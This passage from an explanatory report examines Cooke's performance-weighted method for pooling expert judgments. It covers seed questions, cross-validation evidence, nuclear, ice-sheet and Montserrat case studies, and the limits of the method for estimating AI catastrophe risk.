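The analyst tries several cut-offs, pools the remaining experts at each one, and scores each pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then chooses the cut-off whose pool has the highest product of statistical accuracy and informativeness. In the example, the analyst would compare keeping everyone, dropping B, and dropping both B and C.

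Performance weighting often gives weight to very few experts. A single expert received all the weight in 15 of the 45 studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, which used thirteen seed questions, only two of nine experts received any weight. Cooke calls experts with zero weight "unweighted" rather than rejected, since even an expert with a good score can get zero weight if adding their answers wouldn't improve the pool.

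Performance weighting uses the same few seed questions to set the weights, choose the cut-off and test the pooled estimates, so the pool will tend to look better on them than on new questions. In simulations by Calleo (2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*), performance weights without a cut-off clearly beat equal weights on new questions, but weights with an optimised cut-off did little or no better than equal weights.

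### Why not simply pick the best-scoring mix?

An analyst could instead search for the weights that make the pool score best on the seeds. Cooke and Goossens object that those weights often don't reflect how well each expert did, and that experts might tilt their answers to get the result they want. They require a rule under which, in the long run, experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe. Statisticians call such a rule an asymptotically strictly proper scoring rule, and Cooke's proof that his weights meet this requirement relies on the cut-off.

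Suppose an expert narrows every range to look more informative, so that 20% of true values fall outside instead of 10%. With ten seeds, the shares could match A's, and the score would be 0.83. A hundred seeds in the same proportions would score 0.03. An expert who gives ranges so wide that nothing falls outside, to be safe, might have counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0, which score 0.55. A hundred seeds in those proportions would score 0.0001. The formula multiplies any lasting mismatch by *N*, so enough seeds will push a dishonest expert below any fixed cut-off, where the weight is zero however informative the ranges are. With only ten seeds, though, the penalty for moderate exaggeration is weak.

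The cut-off rule can also exclude a combination of experts that would score higher. In a study of Dutch office rents, the first of three portfolio managers received all the weight. Combining the first and third would have scored higher on the seed questions, but the second was more statistically accurate than the third, so any cut-off that included the third would also include the second.

### The weighted answer to a target question

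Suppose the target question is about next year's losses from one kind of fraud, in millions of dollars. A answers 10, 20 and 40, B answers 50, 55 and 60, and C answers 15, 40 and 70. The analyst averages the experts' distributions by linear pooling.

A's distribution gives a 5% chance of losses above $40 million, and C's gives 50%. With B excluded and weights of 66% for A and 34% for C, the pooled chance is 0.66 × 5% + 0.34 × 50%, or about 20%. Weighting all three experts equally would give 50%, because B is almost certain that losses will be that high. The performance-weighted distribution has a 5th percentile of about $10 million, a median of $26 million and a 95th percentile of $65 million.

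These are global weights, which stay the same for every question. Item weights vary by question because they use each expert's informativeness on that question instead of their average on the seeds. C was more informative than A on the seeds but is very unsure about this target, where C's informativeness score is only 0.07 and A's is 0.61. Item weighting therefore reduces C's weight to 4% and lowers the chance of losses above $40 million from 20% to 7%.

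Item weights let experts reduce their own influence on questions they know little about, but this works only if they can recognize those questions. Cooke reports anecdotal evidence that training in probability makes item weights more useful, and analysts generally use global weights unless item weights do markedly better. Item weights also need care when the question concerns extreme harm, because an expert may give a wide range out of serious concern about a very bad outcome and lose influence as a result.

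### Averaging quantiles

An easier way to combine the answers is to average the experts' stated values, or quantiles. With the same weights, A's and C's values average to about 12, 27 and 50. The median hardly changes, but the chance of losses above $50 million is 5%, compared with 14% when the analyst averages the distributions.

Averaging quantiles and averaging distributions give the most different results when experts' ranges don't overlap. Suppose two experts estimate a percentage, and their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 5, 15 and 25 for one and 40, 50 and 60 for the other. Averaging the quantiles gives 22.5, 32.5 and 42.5. This puts a 90% chance on the range from 22.5 to 42.5, though each expert gives that range only about 13%. Averaging the distributions keeps both experts' views, with likely values clustered around 15 and around 50.

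Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016), in *A commentary on "how to interpret expert judgment assessments"*, prove that averaging experts' quantiles produces a distribution whose density at each quantile is the harmonic mean of the experts' densities at that quantile. A harmonic mean stays close to the smallest number. For 0.01 and 0.99, it is about 0.02, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. One expert who thinks an outcome very unlikely can therefore almost remove it from the group's answer. In 18 of 33 panels, averaged quantiles had a statistical accuracy below 0.05 on the seed questions.

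Colson and Cooke report that Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler favour averaging quantiles because it avoids very wide combined distributions, but they doubt that the width is a problem. The case for averaging quantiles would be stronger if experts' own ranges were usually wide enough. SaferAI's simulation averages distributions instead, using one expert's answers in each run.

### Choosing seed questions

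All of these weights assume that experts who do well on the seeds will also do well on the target. Hanea and Nane sort seeds by subject and by whether the answer already exists:

| | Answer will appear after the experts respond | Answer already exists |
|---|---|---|
| Same field as the target | Most desirable | Reasonably desirable |
| Neighbouring field | Reasonably desirable | Last resort |

For a target about childhood vaccination in Europe in 2030, good seeds would be questions about recent vaccination rates that an official report will publish a month after the experts answer. When the field has no data, seeds can cover similar cases. For example, analysts who wanted to know how a parasite would affect an oyster species it had only recently reached used seeds about other parasite-oyster pairings.

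General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, make poor seed questions. Experts answer them no better than other people, and their scores don't predict how well they will do in their own field. In training slides in *Classical model*, Colson also warns against questions that experts could look up online. A good seed question requires the same kind of reasoning under uncertainty as the target question and asks for the answer in the same format. Hanea and Nane cite a couple of studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on one another. Good scores on one task may therefore be weak evidence of skill at another, even within the same field.

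Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seeds, and Hanea and Nane argue for at least 15 if time allows. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models and found a modest benefit from more seeds. The panel's accuracy on a test of academic knowledge rose from 85.9% with five seeds per subject to 87.4% with 50.

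Extra seeds help less if their answers share a cause. In one study of political violence, eight of the 21 seeds were about the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unusual year could push many of the true answers into the same bin for every expert, even if their ranges were otherwise well judged. Calleo estimates that the 21 seeds carried about as much information as 11 independent ones. In simulations with 30 strongly related seeds, 39% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, although only about 5% should have.

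Using the smaller effective number in the formula corrects for much of this, but the estimate depends on assumptions about which seeds are related. The answers alone can't show whether the experts shared a bias or were all surprised by events. In the political violence study, the correction brought only one of 15 experts close to 0.05, so the panel still looked poorly calibrated.

Cooke and Goossens propose a practical test for the seeds. If the person who commissioned the study would give equal influence to an expert who did very badly on them and one who did very well, the seeds aren't relevant enough, and performance weighting is the wrong method. Seeds that pass this test are much harder to find for an AI catastrophe than for office rents.

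### What the scores leave out

Neither score measures how close an expert's best guess is to the truth. Hanea and Nane describe an expert with counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, and another who gives the same answers except that four of the medians are exactly right. The first expert scores 0.83 and the second only 0.39, because a true value equal to the median counts in the lower bin, so the second expert's middle bins hold six and two. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, explain that the method ignores distance because seeds often use different units, and there is no obvious way to add an error in a bacteria count to one in micrograms per litre.

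The scores also don't reflect the experts' reasoning, although analysts record it. An expert who reached good ranges through a mistaken theory gets the same weight as one who reached the same ranges by understanding the subject. This matters if the theory works for the seed questions but fails for the target question.

The most important limitation for catastrophes is that the scores provide almost no information about probabilities far below 5%. A true value just above an expert's 95% value counts the same as one a thousand times higher. The software also spreads the last 5% of probability evenly up to the end of the background range. In the fraud example, the pooled distribution gives no chance to losses above $76 million, a limit set by the 10% extension and not by any expert. Directly testing a claimed probability of one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 independent cases to have a 95%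 chance of seeing the event at least once.

Cooke also devised a version for yes-or-no events, in which experts sort events into groups such as "10% likely" and "20% likely". This is closer to the form of an AI catastrophe risk estimate, but Hanea and Nane note that it has rarely been used and needs many more seeds. The studies that Cooke and Goossens reviewed all used ranges for quantities.

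## What is the record of performance weighting in nuclear and environmental risk analysis?

Nuclear safety relied on experts' estimates before Cooke devised a way to score them. Colson and Cooke cite an overview that dates structured expert judgment to large engineering studies from 1975, the year of the Reactor Safety Study. Experts on such questions usually disagree, because they are consulted when measurements haven't settled the matter, and the analyst has to decide how to handle the disagreement.

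The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1997 guidance on earthquake hazards aimed to represent the views of the whole expert community, so an expert with an unusual opinion on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5. This is a sensible way to describe a profession, but it gives very little influence to a lone expert who happens to be right.

In the 1990s the Commission and the European Union jointly studied how radioactive material would spread and harm people after a reactor accident. Cooke and Goossens explain that the organisers chose the panels to represent different groups equally and gave every expert the same weight. The experts also answered seed questions, which made it possible to calculate how performance weights would have done. The table shows the statistical accuracy and informativeness of the equally weighted and performance-weighted pools.

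| Panel | Experts | Seeds | Accuracy, performance weights | Accuracy, equal weights | Informativeness, performance weights | Informativeness, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread through the air | 8 | 23 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.09 | 0.86 |
| Settling in dry weather | 8 | 14 | 0.52 | 0.001 | 1.34 | 1.18 |
| Washing out by rain | 7 | 19 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Transfer through animals | 7 | 8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 2.70 | 1.78 |
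| Transfer through soil | 4 | 31 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Dose inside the body | 8 | 55 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Early health effects | 9 | 15 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Equal weights did very badly on dry settling because 13 of the 14 true values were above the pool's median. If the medians had been sound and the questions independent, the chance of 13 or more being above would have been about 1 in 1,000. On soil, every expert and every pool failed, and weighting can't make up for the lack of a well-calibrated expert. Cooke and Goossens found no explanation for the failure in the data and attributed it to a small panel and bad luck.

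These figures flatter performance weighting, because the same seeds set the weights and tested them.

### From experts' ranges to a reactor model

An accident model needs coefficients that nobody observes directly, such as the rate at which a substance moves from one layer of soil to the next. The institutes that maintained the models of soil, plants and animals could not find experts able to give ranges for these coefficients. But experts could give ranges for measurable quantities, and analysts then worked backwards from those ranges to the coefficients, a technique called probabilistic inversion.

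In an invented example, an analyst models the fraction of a contaminant left in the topsoil after *t* years as e^(−*kt*). Experts can't judge the rate *k*, but they can judge how much will remain after ten years. Their pooled 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles are 20%, 50% and 80%. Solving for *k* gives 0.161, 0.069 and 0.022 per year, which run from high to low because a higher rate leaves less behind. The analyst builds a distribution for *k* from these values, and each run of a Monte Carlo simulation draws one value from it.

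Real models have many coefficients that jointly affect many measurable quantities. To handle this, analysts can draw thousands of sets of coefficients, run the model on each, and adjust the weight of each set until the outputs match the experts' ranges.

Inversion can also reveal a faulty model. In the example, a median of 50% after ten years implies a median of 12.5% after thirty. If the experts instead give a median of 25% after thirty years, no distribution for *k* fits both answers, so either the experts or the formula must be wrong.

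### Ice sheets and sea level

The melting of the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets is the largest source of uncertainty in forecasts of sea level, and computer models of the ice remain limited. The appendix to *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, describes how they questioned experts about the melting. In early 2018, thirteen experts met in Washington and nine near London. The team excluded the answers of two who had misread a definition or a baseline, which left twenty.

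The experts gave ranges for snow accumulation, meltwater runoff and ice discharge into the sea on each of three ice sheets, under two warming paths and at four dates, or 72 quantities in all. They also answered 16 seed questions. One seed question in an earlier study of the same kind was how much mass Iceland's nine main glaciers and ice caps had gained or lost per square metre in 2009–2010.

The experts' statistical accuracy ranged from 0.52 down to about 0.00000001, and only eight of the twenty scored above 0.01. The cut-off that gave the highest combined score would have kept only two experts. The team preferred wider representation and kept all eight, which lowered the combined score only slightly, from 0.491 to 0.480. The eight experts' weights were 30%, 28%, 11%, 9%, 8%, 7%, 4% and 3%.

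With 5 °C of warming, the pool's median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise by 2100 was 51 centimetres, and its 95th percentile was 178. With 2 °C, the figures were 26 and 81. In the warmer case, adding the expansion of warmer seawater and the melting of other glaciers raised the 95th percentile for total sea-level rise above two metres.

The appendix lets readers see how much the weights mattered. The next table gives the contribution in centimetres by 2100 with 5 °C of warming. It leaves out about eight centimetres that the team added to every figure for melting at the existing rate.

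| Pool | Links between processes | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight experts, performance weights | As the experts judged them | 43 | 170 |
| Same eight, equal weights | As the experts judged them | 46 | 179 |
| Optimised cut-off (two experts) | None | 51 | 130 |
| All twenty, equal weights | None | 81 | 177 |

Excluding the low scorers changed the results a great deal, but how the team weighted the remaining experts hardly mattered. In the two rows that ignore links between processes, weighting all the experts equally, including the low scorers, raises the median by about 60%.

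The links matter because extremes may occur together. Earlier nuclear studies had asked how likely one quantity was to exceed its median if another did. Bamber and colleagues also asked about extremes, for example how likely runoff from Greenland was to exceed its 95th percentile if discharge did. That probability would be 5% if the two were unrelated. For 2300, again with 5 °C of warming, the 95th percentiles for the three ice sheets add up to 1,208 centimetres. The 95th percentile of their total would be 823 centimetres if the sheets were independent, because all three would then exceed their 95th percentiles together in one case in 8,000. With the links the experts described, it is 966 centimetres. *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks* has since reworked the same elicitation as a network model.

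The American and European panels met separately and reached similar medians, 44 and 42 centimetres, using each panel's own performance weights. In the nuclear work, the authorities in Brussels at first insisted that two teams recruit different experts and question them independently, and those results also converged strongly. This agreement is evidence that the procedure is repeatable, but two panels that have read the same literature can share a mistake, and nobody will know the true figure for 2100 for a long time.

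### The Montserrat volcano

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat began a long eruption in 1995, and expert panels using Cooke's method became a key part of decision-making there. In the first of two panels that Cooke and Goossens list, 11 experts answered 13 questions, including eight seed questions. One expert received all the weight, with a statistical accuracy of 0.66 and an informativeness of 1.91, compared with 0.53 and 0.82 for the equally weighted pool.

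The second was a follow-up with 77 experts and only five questions, all of them seeds. One expert again received all the weight, with a statistical accuracy of 0.61 and an informativeness of 3.12, compared with 0.39 and 1.15 for the equally weighted pool. Anyone would score 0.61 on five seeds if four true values fell inside their ranges, two on each side of the median, and the fifth fell outside. Several of the 77 experts could do this by luck, and the one with the narrowest ranges would then rank first.

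The elicitations went on for years, with roughly the same questions but changing conditions and some turnover among the experts. Bamber and colleagues report good consistency over more than seventy rounds. Consistency is useful to an observatory that has to give advice every few months, but it is weaker evidence than accuracy because a panel can be consistently wrong. The volcano's repeated eruptions do, however, provide outcomes to compare with the forecasts.

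### Testing the weights on other questions

The cleanest test would score the pools after the answers to the target questions are known. In the study of Dutch office rents, the true rents for 15 target questions became known a year later. Over all 31 questions, the performance-weighted pool had a statistical accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.005 for the equally weighted pool. But the analysts recalculated the weights using all 31 answers, so this wasn't a pure test.

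Researchers usually have to hold back some of the seeds instead, a method called cross-validation. With ten seeds, they can set the weights on eight and test the pool on the other two. They repeat this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight and average the scores. Colson and Cooke did this for 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, using about 80% of the seeds to set the weights. Performance weighting had the higher combined score (statistical accuracy times informativeness) in 26 of the 33. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least that lopsided would be about 0.001.

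Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weighting did better in 42 of them. Only 133 of the 516 experts had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, a level that about 95% of perfectly calibrated experts should reach, but most panels had one or two members who reached it.

Performance weighting did worse than equal weighting in several of the environmental studies among the 33, including an earlier ice-sheet panel and studies of eruptions in Iceland and the volcanoes around Naples. It did clearly better in studies of the volcano of Tristan da Cunha, invasive carp in Lake Erie and nitrogen in Chesapeake Bay. Its worst result was in a study of surgical procedures in San Diego, where its combined score was less than half that of equal weighting.

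In 2016, Bamber and colleagues defended the earlier ice-sheet study against critics partly by citing performance weighting's record across dozens of other panels. In the later cross-validation, performance weighting did about 12% worse than equal weighting on the ice-sheet panel's seed questions. A good average record is a reason to choose the method in advance, but it can't show that the weights were right in a particular case.

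### Narrower ranges, slightly less accurate

In tests on held-back seeds, performance-weighted pools scored higher overall than equal-weighted pools because they were about twice as informative. Their average statistical accuracy was lower, at 0.43 against 0.54. Multiplying 0.43/0.54 by two gives about 1.6, close to the overall advantage of 1.63 that Cooke and colleagues report.

Doubling informativeness roughly halves the width of a range. If an equally weighted pool puts next year's losses between $20 million and $100 million, the performance-weighted pool might give $40 million to $80 million, and its ranges would match the truth slightly less well. The narrower range is probably better for someone comparing two policies, who can't do much with very wide ranges, but an engineer who builds a sea wall to the 95th percentile may prefer the wider one.

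The accuracy test is also coarse when only two seeds are held back. If both true values fall inside the pool's range, the pool scores 0.94 when they lie on opposite sides of its median and 0.36 when they lie on the same side. Averaging over many splits helps, but the splits reuse the same few seeds.

The size of the advantage depended mainly on the best expert's statistical accuracy. When that was above 0.5, performance weighting scored 2.1 times as high as equal weighting; otherwise the ratio was 1.2. The number of experts and the number of seed questions mattered less. Performance weighting therefore seems to work mostly by identifying one or two good experts.

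Cooke and colleagues also checked how close the pools' medians were to the truth, which the scores don't measure. Averaging the experts' medians equally gave errors about 1.58 times as large as those of the best performance-weighted method. Pooling the experts' distributions equally and then taking the median reduced errors by a factor of 1.29 compared with averaging the medians, without any performance weighting. That leaves a factor of about 1.22 for the weights, and the comparison seems to have used the same seed questions that determined the weights.

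### Early tests and the trouble with leaving one out

Robert Clemen first asked how well the weights perform on new questions. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others and tested the pool on the missing one. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in five. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same test to larger sets of studies and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40.

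Colson and Cooke answer that this test is biased against performance weighting, and give an example. One expert says a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, weights based on how well each expert predicted the tosses are equal, and the pooled chance of heads is 50%. If one tail is left out, the remaining tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's forecast as under the second's, so the pooled chance of heads rises to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%. The pool then gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Leaving out a head likewise gives the missing head a 32% chance, so the method looks worse on every toss than the original pool would.

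The example is convincing. A milder version of the same bias should affect any test that holds back seeds, including Colson and Cooke's own, so their 26 wins out of 33 are a little more impressive. Colson and Cooke also note that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from the published scores for the same studies.

Cooke divided the seed questions from 13 large panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting won 20 of the 26 comparisons. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies, and performance weighting won in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke removed studies that overlapped or had been divided into parts, combined Eggstaff's results with their own, and counted 54 wins in 73 studies.

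### Weights that swing with the seeds

Removing a single seed question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more, and this can change the expert's weight. In the 2018 ice-sheet study, there are 560 ways to choose 13 of the 16 seeds, and eight experts received some weight in at least one of them. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three seeds were left out.

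Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. The pool that Bamber and colleagues used was more stable. With the cut-off fixed at 0.01, dropping any one seed changed the pooled distribution less than the experts differed from the panel's average. A low, fixed cut-off that keeps several experts seems safer when there are few seeds.

De Nooy (2025), in *Cooke's Classical Model*, removed experts and seed questions from the same 49 studies to measure how much the pools' statistical accuracy changed. It generally changed less in studies with more experts. More surprisingly, it also changed less in pools with optimised weights than in equally weighted ones. The weights themselves can still change while the score stays steady, because two quite different sets of experts can score equally well.

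### Who does the evaluating

Most of the favourable evidence comes from people who developed or use the method. Cooke invented the method, helped write its software and co-wrote both large cross-validation studies. Thomas Mazzuchi worked on Eggstaff's test and later published with Cooke. The least favourable results, from Clemen and from Lin and Cheng, came from outside this group, though their test had the flaw described above. Colson and Cooke regard Eggstaff's program, which they corrected, as the only cross-validation code thoroughly checked against Cooke's software.

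The results could still be right. Cooke and Goossens made their data available so others could repeat the analysis, and some have. In 2017 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine also concluded that performance weights usually outperform a simple average.

A more serious concern is that the tests judge each pool by statistical accuracy times informativeness, the same product that sets the weights. Lin and Ssu-Wei Huang's alternative was the Brier score, which rates forecasts one at a time. Cooke objects that adding up such scores can hide poor calibration. An expert who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads on each of 100 tosses gets the same total whether it lands heads 50 times or 100 times. The objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the product gives accuracy and informativeness the right balance. Equal weighting scores better on accuracy alone in the tests on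 held-back seeds.

### Scrambling the experts

Cooke and colleagues also tested the experts without pooling their judgments, to see whether differences in their scores could be due to luck, such as a good day or a lucky choice of seed questions. If so, it shouldn't matter which expert gave which answer.

In a hypothetical panel, two experts answer ten seed questions. The first expert's ranges contain nine of the true values. The second's contain three, all on questions the first also got right, so the experts differ on six questions. If a coin toss for each question decided which of two imaginary experts got which answer, the imaginary experts would usually have about six hits each, and a gap as large as the original would appear only 1 time in 32. A gap of nine to three is therefore unlikely to be luck.

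For each of the 49 panels, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers 1,000 times in this way and compared the real scores with the shuffled ones. If luck explained everything, the real panel's average statistical accuracy would exceed 95% of the shuffled averages in two or three panels, but it did so in 20. They estimate that luck alone could explain the results in about 11 of the 49. Cooke repeated the test on 58 panels in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (2022) and estimated the share that luck could explain at between a fifth and a quarter.

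This is strong evidence that some experts judge their own uncertainty better than others, at least across the seeds of one study. An analyst can accept that and still use equal weights if she thinks ten or fifteen seeds measure the differences too poorly to use, just as equal weights can beat badly estimated ones when mixing a manager's forecast with a model's. Cooke and colleagues are therefore wrong to argue that anyone who uses equal weights must be assuming that the differences are luck. Only the cross-validation results bear on whether the seeds measure the differences well enough, and they favour performance weights by less.

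### The case for equal weights

Cooke and colleagues complain that supporters of equal weighting only raise doubts and never have to prove anything themselves. The critics they have in mind are Robert Winkler and colleagues. But there are some positive arguments for equal weighting. It takes little work, whereas most of Cooke and Goossens's studies took one to three months of a person's time, partly to develop seed questions. Because equal weighting doesn't use seed questions, nobody can influence the result by choosing them. It also suits a panel whose members represent rival interests, as in the joint nuclear studies.

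The largest single application, the World Health Organization's study of foodborne disease, gave performance weighting only modest support. In that study, 73 experts answered questions in 112 overlapping panels. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food* reports that equally weighted pools tended to be more statistically accurate, while performance-weighted pools were much more informative. According to *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, performance weighting had the higher combined score in 62% of cases. These scores used the same seed questions that set the weights, so performance weighting would be expected to do well. In the same kind of comparison across 58 separate studies, Cooke counts 53 in which performance weighting scored higher. Colson and Cooke reasonably left the WHO panels out of their pooled analysis because so many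 shared members, but the weaker result deserves a mention beside the stronger ones.

Performance weighting can also give junior experts more influence than senior ones. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* describes nine participants who answered 14 seed questions and then estimated the chance that various patients would die within 30 days. Only two, both surgeons in training, had a statistical accuracy above 0.05, and together they received 93% of the weight. The performance-weighted estimates ranged from 12% to 51% across the patients, compared with 21% to 63% under equal weights. The two trainees may have been better judges, which weighting by seniority would have missed, or they may have been lucky on 14 questions, in which case the method reduced a panel of nine almost to two without good reason.

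An analyst can also run the risk model separately with each expert's answers, instead of pooling them, to see whether the decision depends on whose answers are used.

Cooke and Goossens are less strict than the dispute suggests. They recommend telling the client which pool scored best and which others are acceptable. If the equally weighted pool is accurate enough on the seed questions, they see "no scientific objection" to using it. Judging that accuracy requires seed questions. Without them, nobody would have discovered that the equally weighted pool for dry settling was badly wrong.

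## Does that record carry over to a catastrophe with no precedent?

Performance weighting relies on the inference that experts who score well on seed questions deserve more weight on the target question. The record described above supports part of this inference, since experts who do well on some seeds tend to do well on others. For it to extend to the target, the seeds and the target must also draw on the same kind of knowledge. Errors must carry over, so that someone whose ranges are too narrow on the seeds also gives ranges that are too narrow on the target. The process behind the answers must not change in between. *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft* (2008) sets a similar standard, describing good seeds as "closely resembling the variables of interest".

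| Requirement | Reactor accidents | Ice sheets | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same knowledge | Mostly: the air carries a test release much as it carries fallout | Partly: recent melting involves the same ice, but not 5 °C of warming | Weakly: test results and incident counts don't show whether people could contain a hostile system |
| Similar errors | Probably: both answers are ranges for physical quantities | Probably for 2050, doubtful for 2300 | Unknown: the target is one yes-or-no event |
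| Stable process | Yes for the physics, less so for designs and operators | Doubtful: ice could start retreating in ways that are rare today | No: the systems, their users and their safeguards keep changing |

Reactor accidents are the best case, but only for their consequences, which were the subject of a joint EU–US study that Cooke and Goossens (1999) mention in a guide for the European Commission. The seed scores from that study are evidence of how well experts understand the spread of fallout, but very weak evidence of how well they understand how often reactors melt down. An estimate of AI catastrophe risk is more like an estimate of meltdown frequency, because it is mostly about whether the disaster happens at all.

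In their later review, Cooke and Goossens also explain that a question suits expert judgment when relevant theories and measurements exist but nobody can measure the quantity itself. This rules out the speed of light, which physicists have measured, and the inclinations of a god, on which there are no experts. Their example of a suitable question is how toxic a substance is to humans, which toxicologists can study through tests on other species.

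Parts of an AI risk model are like the toxicity question. For instance, researchers can measure how much an AI system helps novices with a laboratory task. They have no comparable test for the chance that humanity would fail to contain a system more capable than itself. If an analyst can't find relevant seed questions, Cooke and Goossens recommend settling for a census of expert opinion, or a panel that balances the interested groups, instead of "rational consensus", in which the parties commit to a method before they see its result.

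Researchers dispute whether seed scores carry over even to ordinary targets. *Forecasts or fortune-telling* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) recounts an exchange between Cooke and two critics, Bolger and Rowe, who argue that seed scores mostly reflect skill at expressing uncertainty. An expert who knows little but gives suitably wide ranges can outscore one who knows more but is overconfident, and the critics see no reason for this advantage to carry over to the target. Cooke answers that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that he sees no reason why calibration would not carry over. His assumption seems fair when the seeds and the target are both next year's office rents, but it is much less safe when the seeds are counts and prices and the target is a single probability for something that has never happened.

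### Tests against the target itself

Cross-validation can't settle the dispute because it only tests whether experts' performance on some seed questions predicts their performance on other seed questions. Colson and Cooke note that researchers can rarely observe the answers to the target questions, which is why they consult experts.

There are exceptions. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, mentions a few studies whose targets later became known, including Dutch office rents. Many more such targets come from the volcano on Montserrat. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, compared 110 of the expert committee's scenario probabilities, usually for the next 12 months, with what the volcano then did.

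They used the Brier skill score, which is positive when a forecast has a better (lower) Brier score than an uninformed baseline. Suppose the committee gives a 20% chance of a large collapse, the baseline gives 50%, and no collapse happens. The Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.25, so the skill score is 1 − 0.04/0.25, or 0.84. Of the 75 forecasts about hazards that could kill people, 83% had a positive skill score.

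This is much closer to the evidence required for the inference. It shows that the committee beat an uninformed forecast, but it doesn't test whether weighting the members' judgments beat averaging them equally. The result also depends heavily on the choice of baseline, since a low probability always scores better than a high baseline when the event doesn't happen. Aspinall and Wadge had also taken part in the process they were assessing.

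They also treat each assessment as valid only until the next significant event, after which the committee has to judge the probabilities again. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe wanted AI risk models to be reassessed after similar events, such as the release of a much more capable system or a new kind of attack. Under that rule, an estimate made today for 2050 would have to be redone many times before anyone could check it.

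### How many quiet years it takes

Cooke's scores are least informative about the part of the distribution where catastrophes lie. Two experts might both put the 95th percentile of next year's losses from some kind of attack at $100 million, while one gives a 1% chance of losses above $10 billion and the other gives 1 in 100,000. If their stated percentiles also match on every seed question, they will get the same score and the same weight, even though their probabilities of a loss above $10 billion differ by a factor of 1,000.

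An analyst could instead test a small probability directly, by counting. If an event has probability *p* in each of *N* independent trials, the chance that it never occurs is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which such a quiet record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*N* = 0.05

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/*N*.

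| Trials with no occurrence | 3/*N* | Exact upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 25.9% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

It takes about 300 trials without an occurrence to support the claim that a risk is below 1% per trial. Ten years without an AI catastrophe, counted as ten trials, would only rule out yearly risks above about 26%. Even that bound is too low, because AI systems in the early years were far weaker than the latest ones, so fewer than ten of the trials are relevant to today's risk. The bound is also not an estimate of the risk, since we would also expect ten years without a catastrophe if the yearly risk were one in a million.

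The same arithmetic applies to a forecaster's record. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and those estimates are accurate, about three of the events will happen. If none do, the estimates were probably too high, because at a true rate of 1% there is only a 5% chance that none would happen. Few AI experts have answered anything like 300 independent questions about rare events.

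Safety engineers have faced this problem for longer. Rae and Alexander cite the finding that even the least demanding level in standards for safety-critical systems sets failure rates too low to demonstrate. The engineers who estimate those rates never find out whether they were right. Rae and Alexander think an expert's probability in such cases is an endorsement of the design and the process behind it, written as a number.

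### The sceptics' case

Rae and Alexander ask what could make an expert better than other people at estimating the risk of a major accident. An expert might have private information, understand the causes unusually well, or be good at forecasting in general. These advantages are all weakest when there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well.

The evidence that Rae and Alexander review is discouraging. In one experiment, insurance underwriters judged death rates in the population, a subject they dealt with at work, and did only slightly better than lay people. In other research, experts were no more accurate than lay people on questions whose answers became known only later, yet they gave narrower ranges. Rae and Alexander think that expertise grows with practice only if people get clear feedback, and major accidents are too rare to provide it.

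They do leave room for experts on "well understood local causal mechanisms". Predicting how much a given amount of carbon dioxide will warm the planet is a different task from predicting how governments will respond to the warming. On this view, an expert's judgment might deserve special weight on whether an AI system can break into a certain type of network, but not on whether governments would cooperate in time to stop an AI system that had escaped.

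They argue that past performance is the only way to identify people who are better at forecasting risk, and that rare disasters provide too little of it. They therefore favour a simple average over any complicated method of combining opinions. They worry that complicated methods make an estimate look more valid without making it so. An example would be weighting experts' estimates of human extinction risk to two decimal places based on their answers to questions about ransomware. Their paper predates the cross-validation of 49 studies, but the objection still applies because those tests also compared performance on seed questions with performance on other seed questions.

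In the essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar argument to AI and add a political one. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to past frequencies, a tested theory or a personal track record.

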